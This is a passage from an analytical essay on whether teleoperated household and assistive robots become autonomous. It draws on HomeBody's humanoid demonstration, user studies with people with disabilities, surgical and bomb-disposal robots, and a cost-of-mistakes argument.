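The result shows that the robot's own recordings need not be the main source of improvement. Both models had also learned the three chores from data collected elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that robots can skip task training. Figure's robots failed in 183 of 420 trials, based on the count in 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), so they would still need a lot of help as a commercial service.

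### A general model in an unseen kitchen

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general model that understands images and text, to a Unitree G1 humanoid without any new robot training. The robot already had ready-made skills: it could walk to a place, pick up an object, put it down, open a drawer and take something out of it. Astra decided which skill to use next and on what.

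The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen while Astra chose where it should look. Astra then used the images and laser measurements to build a digital model of the room, which let the robot keep track of objects it could no longer see. When a skill failed, Astra received the result and could try something else.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked the robot to put the coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen and the spoiled milk and juice cartons in the trash. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

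Two demonstrations are too few to establish how often the system would succeed. The robot can also be slow, and Huh and colleagues' video of it taking an object from a drawer plays at 4 to 14 times normal speed. A mistake with medicine could be dangerous even if every movement is gentle.

Still, HomeBody weakens the premise that teleoperation has to supply the data. A simple robot relies on a person for perception and judgment, but in HomeBody a model supplied both without having been trained for that kitchen. A manufacturer could connect such a model to any robot with a few reliable skills. Simple movements may make those skills easier to program, but a minimalist body isn't necessary, since HomeBody ran on a humanoid.

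### What users with disabilities prefer

Hello Robot regards the user's control over the robot as a feature. Blaine Matulevich, one of its engineers, added that people want to feel embodied in the robot. If so, software that takes over the arm could remove part of what they value, and customers might resist it.

Two small studies suggest that people with disabilities don't necessarily prefer more autonomous robots. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) tested a robotic arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. The participants practiced for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some steered the gripper themselves, while others clicked on an object in the camera image for the arm to fetch.

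Both groups took about the same time. The automatic mode required significantly less effort, but its users weren't correspondingly more satisfied. People who steered the arm became faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks, so they may have enjoyed getting better at it.

An important weakness of this comparison is that participants rated one mode without having tried the other. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each person to a single mode. Someone who had never used manual control couldn't know how much effort the automatic mode saved them.

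In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments compare versions of a robotic arm that fed them fruit. In the low-autonomy version, participants chose how the fork should pick up the fruit, how it should approach their mouths, and when. In the partly autonomous versions, the robot made one of these choices itself. Participants had no clear preference for the added autonomy.

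This is weaker support for human control than it sounds, because even the low-autonomy version was supervised autonomy with a few more questions. The robot still found the fruit, speared it and moved the fork by itself. The study shows that people didn't mind answering the questions, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted to steer the fork with a joystick. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the study online with eight more people, participants seemed to prefer the least autonomy when errors were frequent, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

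People may care more about choosing what happens than about commanding each movement. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (2025), seven participants thought a robot would let them do what they wanted without waiting for an assistant or relative. One said having assistants in the house felt like being "at work". For that person, a robot that needed a remote worker might bring back some of that social pressure.

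Autonomy can still conflict with users' sense of control. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) cites research in which more robotic assistance improved performance but reduced people's sense of controlling their own actions. Users who accept that loss for one task may refuse it for another. Evans wanted more autonomous routines, and when the robot walked by itself, Samuel Kunz slightly preferred it to human help. A manufacturer could let residents turn each autonomous function on or off instead of guessing which ones they want.

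### Surgeons and bomb technicians still steer

Teleoperation does not tend to produce autonomy in every field. American regulators cleared the da Vinci surgical robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000, and more than 25 years later surgeons still normally control its movements directly. A surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy the movements inside the patient.

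The da Vinci's software scales down the surgeon's hand movements and filters out tremors. This fits the premise about cheap software fixes, but these fixes improve human control instead of replacing it. The robot also produces many recordings that could train software, so a shortage of data alone can't explain why a surgeon still controls it.

Bomb-disposal robots are an even better test because many of them are simple. The British Army introduced the Wheelbarrow, a remotely controlled vehicle, in 1972. Later models typically have tracks, cameras and one arm, and technicians still steer them. iRobot made two simple robots, the PackBot and the Roomba. Soldiers used the PackBot to inspect bombs, and it stayed mostly teleoperated, while the Roomba worked by itself from the beginning.

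The argument leaves out how much harm a mistake can do. A manufacturer has a financial reason to automate a task if

minutes saved × cost per minute > extra mistakes × harm per mistake

Suppose software saves two minutes of a $25-an-hour operator's time on each load of towels, a saving of 83 cents. If it ruins one more $10 towel in every 100 loads, the mistakes cost 10 cents per load, so automation saves money overall. Suppose other software replaces two hours of a surgeon's time, worth $1,000 in total. If it causes one more serious injury in every 1,000 operations, and each injury costs $5 million, the extra injuries cost $5,000 per operation. That is more than the $1,000 saved, so the surgeon should stay in control.

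The same formula favors autonomy once software makes fewer mistakes than the person. It also explains some exceptions in surgery, such as the robot Robodoc, which surgeons first used in 1992 to cut a cavity in a patient's thighbone along a path they had planned. Bone is rigid and can be held still, so errors are easier to prevent than in soft tissue.

Homes contain both kinds of task. Folding towels is unlike surgery or bomb disposal, but lifting a person out of bed resembles both in that mistakes can be severe and a capable person has to be present anyway.

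### Whether the simple body matters

Complicated robots have also started out under human control. In *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2019), 15 people with profound motor deficits operated a PR2, the large research robot that Evans also used. They controlled it from far away to complete a standard test of arm function with a maximum score of 57. Their median score was 3 with their own bodies and 17 with the robot. Researchers at Berkeley had already programmed a PR2 to fold towels by itself in 2010, although each towel took about 25 minutes.

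The examples so far don't sort neatly by body.

| Robot | Body | Who controlled it at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Simple | Its own software | It stayed autonomous |
| Stretch | Simple, later less so | Mostly a person, with some autonomous demonstrations | It drives itself, but people usually control the arm |
| Bomb-disposal robots | Often simple | A person | People still steer them |
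| Da Vinci | Complex | A person | Surgeons still steer it |
| Tau's humanoids | Complex | A person | They vacuum and mop alone, but people still make the beds |

Five hand-picked examples can't establish a cause, but they do show that a simple body doesn't guarantee growing autonomy and a complex one doesn't prevent it. The task predicts the outcome better than the body does. Floor cleaning, for example, tolerates mistakes whether the robot is a disc or a humanoid.

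Simplicity could still help robots become autonomous sooner. For the price of one PR2, a university could have bought 22 of the first Stretch robots, so many more researchers could write software for them. Hello Robot's founders told Fortune that simplicity is the point of their robot. One benefit for Platt is that he doesn't have to worry about Stretch falling over if something goes wrong. A robot that does little harm when it makes a mistake can work alone sooner, because the right-hand side of the inequality is smaller.

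Simplicity can also limit a robot's autonomy. A robot whose gripper can't turn a key won't learn to do so from any amount of data, and a robot without rear sensors shouldn't reverse unsupervised. Hello Robot had to make Stretch heavier and less minimalist before offering its most complete set of autonomous functions.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a robot's body by giving a simple robot and a complicated one the same chores, software budget and hours of teleoperation, then comparing how quickly each robot's need for human decisions fell. Comparisons between products can't isolate that effect, because the companies behind them also differ in money, customers and goals.

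### Unplanned drift and planned autonomy

A robot can become more autonomous without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a manufacturer adds self-charging because residents forget to plug the robot in. A year later, the company adds automatic driving because steering down the hallway is tedious, and then a timer that starts the laundry while the family is out. Each change fixes one annoyance, but together they let the robot do chores that once required a person at the controls, even when nobody is home.

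Other companies treat teleoperation as a temporary stage from the start. Tau, for example, plans to replace its operators with software trained on their work. Because Tau intends this change, its success would be weak evidence about whether simple or human-controlled designs become autonomous without anyone planning it.

Xue's model for such a plan is Tesla. The company sold its first car in 2008, introduced driver-assistance hardware in 2014 and began its larger push toward self-driving in the 2020s. Customers paid for cars they wanted to drive anyway, and their driving produced training data. Xue concedes the comparison is imperfect because a car is useful without autonomy, while a household robot that can't do chores by itself seems worthless.

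How useful a teleoperated robot is depends on the customer. Someone who can load a dishwasher gains little from steering a robot to do it, but a robot that Platt steers himself is useful to him from the first day. Companies that serve people with severe disabilities may therefore be under less pressure to automate quickly than companies that sell convenience. The companies serving disabled people also have fewer customers, so they collect less data.

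Investors, however, encourage early deployment. *Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people's homes?* quotes a report in which Bullhound Capital argues that the first companies to deploy gain operating experience their competitors can't buy. A company that believes this has a reason to put teleoperated robots in homes even at a loss, because it expects the recordings to be valuable later.

Outsiders can look for signs of a plan, such as the company keeping recordings of interventions to train its software, announcing a date for reducing its staff, or setting a price that only makes sense with many robots per operator. Hello Robot shows fewer of these signs than Tau, but it isn't a pure case of drift, because it has promoted autonomy from early on.

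The difference matters to residents because unplanned drift gives them no obvious moment to object. They may approve each update without considering how much less they now supervise, and they can become less attentive and get less practice. Before each update, a manufacturer could show them every function the robot already performs without asking.

### Driving, grasping and touching people

The premises hold to different degrees for different parts of a robot's work.

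| Premise | Driving between rooms | Grasping objects | Touching people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person supplies perception and judgment | Less and less | Often, for unfamiliar objects | Yes, especially the person being touched |
| Attention is slow and costly | Yes | Yes, particularly for people who can give few commands | Yes, but a mistake can cost far more |
| Software is the cheapest fix | Usually | Often, if the object is sturdy | Rarely for the contact itself |
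| Teleoperation supplies the data | Hardly needed | Yes, though other sources are growing | Only slowly, because practice is risky |
| Users and manufacturers accept it | Largely | Usually, if the user chooses the object | Only with close control over timing and approach |

Driving fits the conclusion best, but it barely depends on the premise about data, because a robot can measure a room with lasers, build a map and calculate a route without any data from a person steering. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose destinations on a map and ordinary planning software calculated collision-free paths. The robot found a bed, went to a fruit and vegetable area and returned to the same bed after the researchers had switched off some of the lights. Platt already lets Stretch drive itself, and there is little sign that users miss steering it down hallways.

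Teleoperation helps most with grasping. Fabrics and odd-shaped objects are hard to describe in rules but easy to demonstrate, and a failed grasp usually wastes only a few seconds. People with limited movement also have the most to gain. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* (2016) found that partial automation was significantly faster than manual control for turning knobs and grasping bottles, which require fine movements. Autonomy is likely to grow here, but unevenly, with robots handling towels on their own well before wine glasses.

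Practice and correction work less well for tasks that involve touching people. The shirt-folding robot reached a 97% success rate after 1,200 attempts, many of them failures, but nobody can let a feeding robot miss a person's mouth that often. An expert's correction may also come too late. Even a 97% success rate would be poor for feeding, since a meal of 50 bites would include one or two failures on average.

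Autonomous feeding is technically possible. In part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' robot moved toward the person on its own when its camera detected an open mouth. But the researchers set a protected zone around the face, made the robot stop at a light touch, and had an operator sit close by to halt it. Participants also kept some control over the timing because they could open their mouths when they were ready.

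Such a robot could work autonomously most of the time while a person controls every contact. Suppose each bite takes 60 seconds, and the robot spends the first 50 spearing the food and bringing it near the face. If it does that part alone and the person guides the last 10 seconds, 83% of the working time needs no human decision.
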